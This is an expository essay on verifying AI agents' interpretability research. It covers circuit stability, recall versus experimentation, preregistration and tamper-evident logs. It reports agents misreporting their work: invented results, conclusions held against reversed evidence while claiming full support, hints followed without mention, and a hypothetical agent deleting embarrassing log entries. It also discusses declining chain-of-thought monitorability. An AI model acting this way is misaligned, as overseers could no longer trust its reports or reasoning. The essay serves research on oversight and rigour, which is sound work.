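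The most direct remedy is to test the finding on fresh data, such as the 200 unseen prompts in *Same Fix, Different Weights*. If head 9.9's effect of 1.3 was pure luck, its effect on new prompts should be close to zero. A single test on those prompts at the usual significance level needs no further correction. Guo and colleagues selected features on 7,063 prompts and measured all interventions on a separate 1,755. On the second set, features chosen by estimated causal effect had larger ablation effects than those chosen by association.

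The agent must fix its choice before it uses the second set, and the new prompts must be different enough from the old ones. Researchers generate the indirect-object sentences from 15 templates, so an agent can produce thousands of new prompts just by changing the names. If a head's effect depends on the template, much of the luck that inflated the first result will also inflate the result on those prompts. Reserving whole templates for the second set would be a stricter test.

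### Circuits as statistical estimates

A circuit found by searching is an estimate, and another sample of prompts might have led to a different one. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation by bootstrapping. They drew new datasets at random from the original prompts, with repeats allowed, and reran the whole circuit search on each. They then compared pairs of circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in at least one. This overlap averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks. Two circuits of 26 heads each would overlap by that much if they shared about 19 heads.

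Part of the variation comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of patching a connection varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. Averaging over 100 prompts would reduce the standard error to about 5 per cent of the mean, so this alone is not a serious problem. But the fast approximations that Méloux and colleagues tested are noisier, with standard deviations that often exceed the mean. The search then applies a cutoff, so a small change in a score can add or remove a connection.

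The settings of the search mattered even more than the sample. On a task where Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to complete a date with a later year, two settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections that shared only three, an overlap of 0.086. The circuits disagreed with the full model on almost the same proportion of prompts, 20 and 19 per cent, so an agent could report either one with equally good numbers. On the indirect-object task, one pair of circuits had an overlap of only 0.071, but both disagreed with the model on about 70 per cent of prompts or more, so neither explained it well.

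Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. At that threshold, two circuits of 26 heads each would share 23 or 24 heads. A reviewer with a replayable log could run this check without the agent if the log includes the search code. The reviewer would have to repeat the search on every sample, because resampling only the final measurement would treat the chosen circuit as if the agent had picked it in advance.

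Later work has reduced the variation in circuits between samples of prompts, but it has also found variation between sentence templates, which may be harder to remove. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, tested a new way of scoring connections on separate samples of 1,000 prompts. The resulting circuits overlapped at least as much as those from the leading earlier method, and often more. But when they compared different sentence templates for choosing a singular or plural verb, GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two groups with almost no overlap. Méloux and colleagues had found a fairly high overlap of 0.799 after paraphrasing prompts, though they did not paraphrase the verb task. If the model really uses different circuits for different templates, an agent can change its finding just by choosing which templates to include, and a larger sample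 from the same templates won't reveal this.

Researchers can also test a finished circuit against random ones. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) did this for six published circuits in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. To look for unnecessary connections, they removed each connection in turn and compared the damage with that from removing a randomly added one, using a Bonferroni correction for the number of connections tested. The indirect-object circuit failed this test, and removing about 20 per cent of its connections made little difference to how well it matched the model. It also failed two other strict tests. However, it matched the model better than random circuits that contained 90 per cent of the model's connections.

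In those two other tests, a circuit passes when the data show no significant fault, so a small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the tests miss real faults. Their tests also take the circuit as given, so if an agent had searched thousands of candidates on the same prompts, the p-values would not account for that search. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, lists multiple-testing methods for validating circuits among the things statisticians could still develop.

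A random network is a useful control for the whole procedure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning study in which uncorrected tests showed signs of social judgement in a dead salmon. It describes a similar experiment on BERT, an older language model, with random weights instead of trained ones. Some of the network's internal values still correlated with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences at the 5 per cent level. A Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple tests should remove these results.

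Other false findings would survive a correction because the effect is larger than chance but no larger than in a random network. A researcher can catch these by running the same analysis on 20 networks with randomised weights. If the real network scores higher than all 20, the p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. This test can't decide between two incompatible circuits that explain a behaviour equally well, like the pair with three shared connections. In that case, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that fits. The paper exempts exploratory work from these requirements, and much of an agent's log is exploratory, but the exemption ends when the agent reports a number from its search as the result of a test.

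## What a complete log of experiments still leaves out

Even if a log contains every call an agent made, every call replays within its tolerance, and the report includes every result, a reviewer can't tell whether the agent drew its conclusion from those results or already believed it. The log may also omit hypotheses the agent considered but didn't test, hypotheses that never occurred to it, whole runs that someone discarded, and decisions that people made.

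### An agent that already knew the answer

Haklay and colleagues, whose agent's best clusterings scored much higher than its average ones, also checked whether the agent needed its experiments. They built it on Claude Opus 4.1 and asked it to explain the components of six circuits that human researchers had already published. The agent could patch components, view attention, and use the logit lens, which shows which words a component's output favours. It made 6,382 calls, an average of 14.2 per component analysis. GPT-5 judged whether its explanations matched the published ones.

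One of the six was the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about this circuit without letting it run any experiments. Claude named the original paper, explained the mechanism and listed the heads. In the answer they print, it placed 16 of the 18 heads in their published groups, including all three name movers, one of which is head 9.9. Only two entries were wrong.

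Claude never mentioned during its analysis that it recognised the task. Most of its explanations didn't use the paper's terms, and some didn't match the published explanations, even though it could recite those from memory. A reviewer who searched the log for signs of recall would have found very few.

A model can also guess a circuit it hasn't memorised. Another of the six tasks requires a model to track which object is in which box. Claude said it had no confirmed information about this circuit but described a mechanism broadly like the published one. Haklay and colleagues point out that researchers have documented only a few behaviours in this much detail, so there are not many plausible explanations to choose from.

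Evidence from other fields is mixed. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, report that some agents in their pilot runs recalled the published result of a study of soccer referees instead of analysing the data. But *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover research findings, found that agents did not do consistently better on findings from before the models' training cutoff, after adjusting for difficulty. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, agents given anonymised materials could rarely identify the papers they were reproducing. Recall is probably less of a problem for most findings than for the indirect-object circuit, which is unusually famous. Still, an agent that can't name a paper may be able to guess its conclusion, as Claude did with the boxes.

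A long log of sensible experiments is not in itself evidence that the experiments shaped the conclusion. The simpler system, which chose no experiments and wrote each explanation in a single pass, matched the published explanations about as well as the agent did. This comparison covers only the final explanations, though, and the agent did investigate things the simpler system couldn't, such as whether head 9.9 responds to companies as well as people.

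### Scrambling the results

To find out how much Claude relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results before Claude saw them. They shuffled the values in each result at random and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

result shown = (1 − α) × original + α × shuffled

At α = 0, Claude received the true results, and at α = 1 it received only shuffled ones. Shuffling a head's results, for example, reassigns its attention weights to random words in the prompt. Haklay and colleagues tested the agent and the single-pass system on the indirect-object task at seven values of α, with three runs at each.

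Accuracy barely fell until α passed about 0.7, then dropped substantially for both systems. The drop is good evidence against pure recall, because an agent that ignored its results would have done just as well at α = 1. The nearly constant accuracy at lower α is harder to interpret, because Claude may have been relying on memory or may have recovered the real pattern despite the noise. Haklay and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

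Rough arithmetic suggests that a real pattern could be recovered. In the paper's sample run, head 9.9 put 0.81 of its attention on the recipient's name in one prompt. If about 14 other tokens shared the rest equally, at α = 0.7 the recipient would get about 0.25 and a random token about 0.57, so the random token would look more important in that prompt. Over ten prompts, however, the smaller value would always fall on the recipient, while the larger one would fall on a different kind of word each time (assuming a fresh shuffle for each prompt). At α = 0.9, the recipient's share would be about 0.09, which is much easier to miss.

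The drop at high α shows that Claude changed its answer when the results stopped making sense, but it doesn't prove that the experiments mattered in the original run. When the results agreed with what Claude already knew, memory alone might have led to the same answer. The test also covers only one task and one model from 2025. Newer models have probably read more interpretability papers, perhaps including this one.

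### Testing other findings in the same way

A log of a single run, however detailed, can't show whether the agent's conclusion depended on its results. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) gives a short proof. Suppose two agents make the same calls, get the same results and write the same report, but only one would have changed its conclusion if a patch had returned −1.3 instead of 1.3. Their logs are identical, so a reviewer can tell the agents apart only by rerunning them with changed results.

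Zhang and Li did this with 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in single cells. They edited the data for each question in three ways, leaving the evidence for the right answer intact, removing it, or reversing it so that it supported a different answer. Three Claude models averaged 95 per cent accuracy with the original data and 83 per cent with no data at all. They answered correctly, reacted to the removal of the evidence and followed the reversed evidence in only 41 per cent of cases. In one run, the agent noticed that the gene it needed was missing from the dataset and chose that gene anyway because it was the only option left.

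On ten of the questions, Zhang and Li also replaced the gene names with meaningless codes, and the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58 to 93 per cent. The agents could evidently analyse the data, but when they saw the gene names they often relied on what they already knew about the genes instead.

The problem may be less severe in interpretability, where an agent usually writes an explanation and can't find the answer by eliminating options. A scientist might also have good reason to distrust data that contradict well-known biology. But most of the runs that kept the old answer contain no mention of a conflict.

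A researcher could test whether an agent's finding about head 9.9 came from its experiments by altering what the agent's tools return. The researcher could reverse the evidence by having the tools secretly swap head 9.9 with head 10.7, which attends to the same name but lowers its score. An agent that followed its experiments would then report that head 9.9 lowers the right name's score. If it still reported that head 9.9 copies the name, its conclusion must have come from somewhere else. The researcher could also remove the evidence by having the tools return values from a head that plays no part in the task. The researcher would need several runs with each kind of result, including the true ones, because an agent's reports ordinarily vary between runs.

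Changing the results an agent sees during an investigation requires rerunning the investigation, because the agent will choose different calls. Altering the returned values in the finished log and asking a fresh copy of the agent for its conclusion takes less compute, since the target model doesn't have to run. However, the original agent chose its calls in response to the true results, so they may not be the right experiments for the altered ones. Hiding the head numbers might help keep the agent from recognizing the task, as hiding the gene names did, although a prompt about Mary, John and a drink would still give it away.

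### Hypotheses the agent considered but never tested

Haklay and colleagues' agent wrote three to five hypotheses per round and averaged 4.5 rounds per component, for a total of roughly 13 to 23 hypotheses, including repeats. A log that recorded only the agent's calls would contain none of them, so a reviewer couldn't tell which ones the agent had dropped without testing.

Agents often leave hypotheses untested. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied more than 25,000 agent runs on tasks from molecular simulation to working out the layout of electrical circuits. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the three models studied, to label the steps in the agents' written traces as hypotheses, tests, evidence and so on. In 53 per cent of traces, the agent stated a hypothesis without designing an experiment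 to test it. In 68 per cent, it gathered a result but didn't use it, and in 71 per cent it never updated a belief. These rates may not hold for current agents, since the three models date from 2025 or earlier.

Ríos-García and colleagues could find untested hypotheses because the agents had written them down. A log can also preserve such hypotheses if it includes the agent's reasoning, the text a model produces while working towards an action or answer. For each hypothesis, the reviewer can then look for a call that could have refuted it. This check depends on whether the written reasoning reflects what the model considered.

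### How far to trust recorded reasoning

Researchers often test this with hints. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) begins a question with "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" and an option the model hadn't chosen. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and one might expect its reasoning to mention the hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises experiments, some from 2025, in which models frequently followed a hint without mentioning it. It also cites 2026 work in which models kept producing reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. Claude's knowledge of the indirect-object circuit could likewise have influenced its explanations without being mentioned in them.

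*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a model's written reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint the model used, and that searching for the hint's wording can be misleading. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two 2025 studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task. Planning a series of patching experiments is probably such a task, at least for models that can't plan far ahead without writing.

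It may also help to ask the agent whether the data support its answer, as Zhang and Li did. After the evidence was reversed, agents that kept the old answer claimed full support in 13 per cent of runs, compared with 84 per cent for agents that followed the new evidence.

A reviewer may not be able to get the agent's full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI's reasoning models provide only summaries, which the company presents as a safety measure. A summary could easily leave out a hypothesis that the agent stated in one sentence. DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral returned the full reasoning text as of March 2026, according to *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), so an agent built on one of their models could have a more complete log.

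Even an agent's full written reasoning may be getting less informative. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, note that OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The model can also do many more tasks without any written reasoning. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than the company's earlier models, but that the model's reasoning is still legible and informative. Davies and Bearman recommend that companies give qualified outsiders access to the raw reasoning.

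Recorded reasoning is therefore better for finding untested hypotheses than for showing that there were none. If an agent wrote that head 9.9 might just copy the first name in the sentence, but never tried the names in reverse order, the reviewer has found an omission. If the reasoning doesn't mention that hypothesis, the agent may still have considered it and dropped it without writing it down.

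### Hypotheses that never occurred to the agent

Even a perfect record of an agent's reasoning won't contain an explanation the agent never thought of. This is why the narrow hypotheses in AutoResearchEval were hard to detect from the files. A reviewer can sometimes find what is missing by comparing the agent with other researchers.

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading data for one fund and asked them to test six hypotheses about the market. They based the design on an earlier study with 164 teams of human researchers. All 150 agents measured change over time by fitting a trend line. None used an approach based on relative changes, which 58 per cent of the human teams had chosen. The instructions may explain part of the gap, since they specified an average change per year, which suggests a trend line.

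More runs of the same model may not widen the search much. 87 per cent of the agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose one family of measures for market efficiency, while every agent running Opus 4.6 chose another. A reviewer with only an Opus log might not realise that other measures were available. For an interpretability finding, the reviewer could ask several different models to list possible explanations before showing them the log, then check which ones the logged experiments do not rule out. This would still miss any explanation that none of the models lists.

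The agent's tools also limit which hypotheses it can test. The patching tool in Haklay and colleagues' study reports the effect of each component separately, so it was poorly suited to testing whether one head takes over when another is disabled, as the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit do.

Agents also make choices that they never describe. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) compared the code and reports from 204 AI and 19 human analyses of the soccer-referee data. Around 7 to 9 per cent of the analytical decisions in the code appeared nowhere in the report. Others were presumably described too vaguely to recover, since the AI reports alone revealed only about 64 per cent of the decisions, and the human reports 53 per cent. A replayable log preserves such decisions because it includes the code. A reviewer could see, for example, that an agent used zero ablation throughout,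 but might not learn whether the agent had considered mean ablation.

### Runs that nobody kept

A log usually covers one run, but researchers may start several. Goodfire suggests giving the same open-ended question to several agents at once. The agents typically try different approaches, and the company considers the effort worthwhile as long as one finds something useful. This is a sensible way to generate ideas, but if the researchers publish only the successful run, its log can be complete and replay perfectly without recording that the others took place.

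If an agent reports a false mechanism in 10 per cent of its runs, ten independent runs have a 65 per cent chance of producing at least one false report. A reader of the published log would see only one of those runs and have no reason to correct for the others.

Bertran and colleagues collected 4,946 runs testing one fixed hypothesis on each of three datasets, and independent runs frequently reached opposite conclusions. An auditing model read the transcripts and rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented results, but the remaining runs still disagreed. An auditor who checks one run at a time could therefore approve a sound analysis without knowing that someone had picked it for its conclusion.

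Cost is unlikely to prevent this. Gao and Xiao spent $1,558 on their whole experiment, or about $10 for each agent to do its analysis and revise it twice.

Goodfire notes that agreement between several agents is a form of replication, but this is true only if the agents work independently. In Gao and Xiao's trial runs, agents found and copied one another's output, so the researchers isolated them for the main experiment. In its last stage, they showed every agent the five top-rated reports. Afterwards, 71 per cent of the agents that had measured market efficiency with autocorrelation switched to the measure in those reports, which Gao and Xiao attribute to imitation. Logs from parallel agents should therefore record which files each agent could read, or a reviewer might mistake copying for replication.

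### Decisions made by people

People choose the question, write the prompt and usually decide when to stop. Bertran and colleagues tested the effect of the prompt by describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible, or by encouraging the agent to look for support. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, with the prompt that most strongly encouraged the agent to find support than with the most sceptical prompt. Calling the hypothesis plausible rather than implausible made a modest difference.

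Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the prompts with the code and data. But the prompt in a published log may be the fifth the researcher tried, and the first four would be in the logs of other runs.

An agent's log can also leave out how the question was chosen. Haklay and colleagues disclosed that they gave their agent a list of the components in each circuit, so it never had to decide which heads mattered. In another project, a researcher might try several heads by hand, pick the most promising one and ask an agent to explain it. The agent's log would then leave out the most important selection.

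It is hard to judge when to stop, even when everyone acts in good faith. Goodfire observes that research has no equivalent of the tests a software agent can use to check that its work is finished. Someone has to decide whether to accept a null result or try a few more approaches. If a researcher asks for another attempt after every null result and ends the session after the first positive one, the log may contain the requests but not the reason for stopping. The log would look much the same if the researcher had planned from the start to stop after that attempt.

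Much of what guides these decisions never appears in the agent's files. Goodfire mentions Slack discussions of earlier results, and ideas that a researcher tried long ago and knows are not worth pursuing. Some of those old attempts may have produced evidence against the finding, and a reviewer would have to ask the team about them.

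## Fixing the tests in advance and protecting the record

Nobody can recover a discarded run from the log if it was never recorded. Researchers can reduce this problem by committing to a test before they know its result. Medicine and psychology have tried this for years, as human researchers also measure many things and are tempted to report only the best results.

### Trial registration in medicine

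A clinical trial may measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and a dozen other outcomes. Researchers use one of these, the primary outcome, to judge whether the treatment worked. Public registers such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000, hold a dated copy of each trial's planned outcomes, so readers can check whether the researchers changed them later.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared 55 large heart trials funded by the US government. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 were registered in advance, and 17 showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 later trials were registered before publication, and only 2 showed a significant benefit on that outcome. However, 12 of those 25 showed a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, which researchers could have presented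 as the main result if they hadn't declared a primary outcome.

This comparison can't isolate the effect of registration, because other things changed around 2000. For instance, there may have been fewer effective new heart drugs to test. Eighteen of the later trials also received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so some of them probably registered after they began.

Researchers who register a trial often report different outcomes from the ones they registered. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. It compared each article with the trial's earlier protocol or register entry and accepted any disclosed change. It found discrepancies in 58 trials. The articles correctly reported 76 per cent of the planned primary outcomes and 55 per cent of the secondary ones, and they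 added an average of 5.4 undeclared outcomes per trial. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals 58 letters of correction, and the journals published 23. Two journals published none, although all five endorsed the reporting standard that the articles had broken.

Larger samples show similar results. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined 89 articles and estimated that 29 to 37 per cent of studies had a discrepancy in a primary outcome and 50 to 75 per cent in a secondary one. Many of those articles didn't record whether the authors had disclosed the change, so some discrepancies may have been harmless. In *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials*, the primary outcome changed in 104 of 212 trials, and only 16 reports gave a reason. The changes can also depend on the results. *Outcome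 Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* describes a 2024 study of stroke trials in which omitted outcomes were associated with negative findings and added outcomes with positive ones.

A register is of little use if nobody compares it with the article. According to a survey cited in *Discrepancy review* (2022), only about a third of peer reviewers for clinical trials look at the registration. In one experiment, sending reviewers the registration details had no detectable effect on discrepancies. *Discrepancy review* tested the use of a dedicated reviewer on 21 manuscripts. Checking a clinical trial took a median of 105 minutes with a detailed checklist and 28 minutes with eight guiding questions. Manuscript authors addressed most of the comments. The dedicated reviewers found many registrations too vague to compare with the manuscript, and an agent that registers a hypothesis in one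 loose sentence could create the same problem.

### Registered reports in psychology

Psychologists call the same practice preregistration. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The average share of positive results was almost identical, at 69 and 68 per cent, but the preregistered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116. The comparison may understate the benefit of preregistration, because the researchers counted only results that matched a registered hypothesis in the preregistered studies, but nearly everything in the results section of the others.

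A registered report involves a stronger commitment, because reviewers assess the plan and the journal agrees to publish the study before anyone has seen a result. A negative finding therefore can't prevent publication. Van den Akker and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which 44 per cent of registered reports had a positive result, against 96 per cent of ordinary papers. Authors may choose this format for riskier hypotheses, which would explain part of the gap, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a dated plan works much better when the researchers also have nothing to gain from a positive result.

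Someone who commissions an agent can do something similar by stating in the prompt that a null result is acceptable. The agents that Gunsilius and colleagues tested were instead told to deliver one compelling finding.

### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

Preregistration works best when the data don't exist yet. Researchers who use a language model to label data can try fifty prompts in an afternoon, keep the one that gives the answer they want, and then register it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, June 2026) proposes that researchers develop their method on current models, then register the prompts, settings and analysis, along with a rule for which future models qualify. Only the test on the first qualifying model released afterwards counts, because the researchers couldn't have tried prompts on that model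 before registering.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two questions with known answers. Models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots, were written by AI, and which of two days in 100 food diaries had fewer calories. Each day had fewer calories in about half the diaries. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models from four companies. They counted a combination as a successful manipulation if it led a model to label at least 3 per cent of the reviews as AI-written, or to pick the second day at least 53 per cent of the time.

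| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| False results with a later model to test | 23 | 44 |
| False results that disappeared on the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |
| False results among all valid combinations | 12% | 24% |

The last row helps explain the others. In the diary task, 27 per cent of false results appeared again on the next model, hardly more than the 24 per cent rate among all combinations, so most of them were probably due to luck rather than to prompts that reliably biased the models. A fair coin tossed 100 times comes up heads at least 53 times in 31 per cent of cases. In the review task, 26 per cent of false results appeared again, more than twice the overall rate, so some of those prompts probably biased one model after another. Waiting for a new model protects well against luck but less well against a prompt that misleads models in general.

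The team also followed its own procedure, registering the study on 25 March 2026, six days before Grok 4.20 came out. Of the seven combinations that had given a false result on the previous model, six did not do so on Grok. When the researchers simulated a cheat who registered the most promising combination, testing on the next model still blocked at least 60 per cent of false results. In a separate simulation with real effects, testing on the next model detected them about as often as testing the same model again. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

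Only part of this carries over to interpretability. Thomas and colleagues use the language model as a measuring instrument, so another model can replace it. A study of GPT-2 small is about that particular model. A later model will have different heads, and findings about them could not confirm or refute a claim about head 9.9 in GPT-2 small.

The method would still work when a language model judges steered text, since the researcher could commit to using the next release as the judge. It would also work for general claims. To test whether language models contain heads that copy names, for example, the researcher would register a rule for finding such heads and apply it to the next model with open weights. For a claim about one particular network, the simplest equivalent of an unreleased model is a set of prompts that nobody has written yet.

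### Exploring first, then testing on fresh prompts

An interpretability team could put this into practice in five steps:

1. Before an agent starts a run, a service outside its control opens a numbered record with the question, the prompt, the agent's version and the target model's revision.
2. The agent explores as it likes, and the service logs every call under that number.
3. The agent freezes its claim. It submits the component, the type of intervention, the metric code, the number of prompts, the rule for excluding prompts and the result that would count as failure.
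4. The reviewer writes new prompts, which the agent never sees.
5. A script runs the frozen test once on those prompts, and the result goes into the record whatever it is.

The service closes every record with an outcome, which can be "abandoned". If the test fails, the agent needs a new number to try again, and the reviewer needs new prompts.

Suppose an agent has explored GPT-2 small and found that patching head 9.9 lowers the logit difference by 1.3. It hypothesises that the head copies the name that occurs only once, whether it names a person or a company. It fixes four predictions in advance, each of which passes only if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the patching effect lies entirely above 0.5 logits.

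The reviewer writes ten sentence templates that differ from the agent's in wording and grammar, and fills each with 20 sets of names. Before patching anything, the reviewer applies the exclusion rule, which drops any template on which the unpatched model doesn't give the right name the higher probability, because a head can't contribute to behaviour the model doesn't show. The results below are invented.

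| Fresh prompts | What a rival explanation predicts | Patching effect (95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right name comes first | The original effect was luck: about 0 | 1.0 (0.8 to 1.2) | Pass |
| The right name comes second | The head copies the first name: below 0 | 0.9 (0.6 to 1.2) | Pass |
| Later heads held at their original values | The head only signals to a later head: about 0 | 0.8 (0.6 to 1.0) | Pass |
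| Companies instead of people | The head handles only people: about 0 | 0.2 (−0.1 to 0.5) | Fail |

The interval comes from the variation between templates, not between individual sentences. In the first row, the ten template averages have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.29:

1.0 ± 2.26 × 0.29 / √10 = 1.0 ± 0.21

Here 2.26 is the statistical multiplier for ten values. Treating all 200 sentences as independent would probably give a narrower interval, but it would hide the possibility that the head matters only in some kinds of sentence.

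The effect shrank from 1.3 to 1.0, as expected if the agent picked this head partly because it scored well. The agent can report that head 9.9 copies people's names, but it must also report that its claim about companies failed, because that prediction is in the frozen record. The full claim needed all four tests to pass, so adding predictions made it harder to confirm by luck.

Freezing a test doesn't ensure that its metric is sound. If the agent had frozen a misleading metric, testing on fresh prompts would have confirmed a misleading result. The reviewer should therefore raise any objections to the metric before the test runs, as reviewers of a registered report would.

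### Who keeps the record

An agent that can edit its own log can remove an embarrassing entry. A separate service can prevent this by keeping the log in append-only storage, which the agent can't edit.

Checksums make tampering visible even to people who don't trust the service. Each entry can include a checksum calculated from its own contents and from the checksum of the entry before it:

cₙ = H(entry n, cₙ₋₁)

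H computes a checksum, which changes completely if the input changes at all. If someone alters entry 40, its checksum changes, and so does every later one. A person who controlled the whole log could recalculate them all, so the service should regularly send the latest checksum to an outsider, perhaps the reviewer or a public register. If anyone then changed an earlier entry, the recalculated checksum would not match the outsider's copy.

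These measures show that nobody has edited the log since its checksum was sent off-site, but not that the log was originally complete or truthful. If an agent ran 300 further experiments on another machine and logged none of them, the checksums would still match.

Numbered records let readers notice omitted runs. If a team publishes run 7 and the register contains runs 1 to 10, a reader can ask about the other nine. In *An observational study on the adherence to study registrations*, Thiele and Hirschfeld (2023) used registers this way for research in Germany. They found published articles for 115 of 376 registered studies. Some of the other 261 may have been unfinished, but without the registers an outsider would have had no list to check.

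The numbering is reliable only if the agent can't run the target model without an open record number. A company can enforce this for a large model on its own servers by refusing any call that lacks one. Nobody can enforce it for GPT-2 small, which anyone can run on a laptop. The confirmatory test is the better protection there, because none of the agent's private experiments, however many it ran, used the reviewer's prompts.

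A team could still submit the same false claim to several reviewers until one test passed by chance. Thomas and colleagues address a similar objection, that researchers might secretly register many plans and reveal only the successful one. They say that one registry, AsPredicted, blocks near-duplicate plans and that another, the Open Science Framework, eventually makes every plan public. A registry for interpretability would need both rules.

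### Experiments designed to break the claim

Three of the four tests in the example were attempts to prove the agent wrong about what the head does. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, April 2026) argues that such attempts should become a standard part of any result that agents help to produce, mainly because agents greatly reduce the work involved. Researchers always knew that they should try to refute their own claims, but each extra check took time that they could have spent writing the paper. If an agent can produce a supporting analysis with almost no work from the researcher, it can produce a serious attempt at refutation just as easily, and researchers have little excuse for leaving it out.

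To show the danger, Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same US health survey. They told one to find a link between higher vitamin D and less depression, and the other to find no link. Both succeeded with defensible methods. The first reported that depression scores fell by 0.045 points for every 10 units of vitamin D, a small but significant effect. The second reported a change of almost exactly zero.

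The two results conflict less than they seem to. In the same units, the second agent's confidence interval runs from −0.05 to +0.06, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent used a less precise analysis and presented the uncertain result as an absence of evidence for a link. A test this weak might satisfy a rule that required only an attempted refutation. The frozen record should therefore include the smallest effect each test could detect.

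Fa and Culjak are mostly concerned with agents that reanalyse existing data and can't run new experiments. An interpretability agent, however, can test a rival explanation on the target model within seconds. The main risk is that it will choose rival explanations that are easy to rule out. Having a different model or a human reviewer propose them would reduce that risk. Fa and Culjak don't test whether their standard would reduce the number of false claims, so they support it only by argument.

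### Review that continues after publication

Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where people could keep reviewing a finding after it is published. Researchers would post replications, failed replications, criticisms and small negative results that would never be published as papers. Each claim would link to the specific experiments and assumptions it depends on, and if one of these turned out to be wrong, the platform would alert everyone following the claim.

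Some of this already happens in scattered places. Lan and colleagues mention a forum comment in which a researcher retested the indirect-object circuit with a stricter method and recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference. This matters to anyone who relies on the circuit, but a reader of the original paper could easily miss it.

They also work through an imaginary audit of a model that identifies heart attacks from patients' descriptions. The auditors fix the model version, the tokenizer and the random seeds, then repeat the main patching results on held-out prompts. The effects are about the same size as in the original study, which measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors switch to the difference between the logits for "urgent" and "not urgent", several supposedly important components have no effect or a negative one, a problem that testing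 on new prompts alone had not revealed. The auditors reject the central claim and ask for a new study with a preregistered metric.

The platform had no users when Lan and colleagues proposed it, and they acknowledge that it depends on people taking part. They hope that public credit for reviews and partial results will attract researchers, much as a record of open-source contributions helps programmers find work. A replayable log would make the platform more useful, because a critic could rerun a disputed patch with one setting changed instead of rebuilding the experiment.

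### What journals and conferences could require

Luo and colleagues, whose auditor did much better with logs and code, recommend more directly that journals and conferences require both with every paper an AI system produces, and audit them. They wrote in 2025 that venues judged mainly the paper and only sometimes the code. In June 2026, Thomas and colleagues still described many venues as encouraging authors to share code and data rather than requiring it.

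Medicine's experience suggests that requiring logs would help, but that the requirement would need enforcing. Leading medical editors made advance registration a condition of publication in 2005. According to *Registration of published randomized trials*, the share of published trials with any registration rose from 25 per cent that year to 52 per cent in 2015. A conference that required logs would have to reject papers without them and have someone open the files. It should also ask for the list of numbered runs, because otherwise a paper could comply by including only the log of its one successful run.

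### Exploration, privacy and reviewers' time

The procedure above leaves room for exploration because it restricts only the claims that an agent presents as tested. An agent can publish an exploratory finding without a confirmatory test if the report labels it as exploratory. Much of interpretability consists of looking around inside a model without knowing what will turn up, and some researchers object that fixing a plan in advance suits such work badly. Psychologists have also worried that preregistration leads to dull papers with no room for surprises, but there is some evidence that it doesn't make research less original. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics and rated the registered reports as more rigorous and no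 less novel or creative.

Privacy is a more difficult objection. A full log may contain a company's unreleased prompts, details of its model or personal data from the texts the agent studied. The company could publish only the checksums and show the log to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. For the confirmatory test, it could run the frozen code on the reviewer's prompts and return the measurements, so the weights never leave its servers. The public would then have to trust the auditor, and the reviewer would have to trust the company, as with any replay on closed weights. This would be weaker evidence than an open replay, but much better than a report with no outside check.

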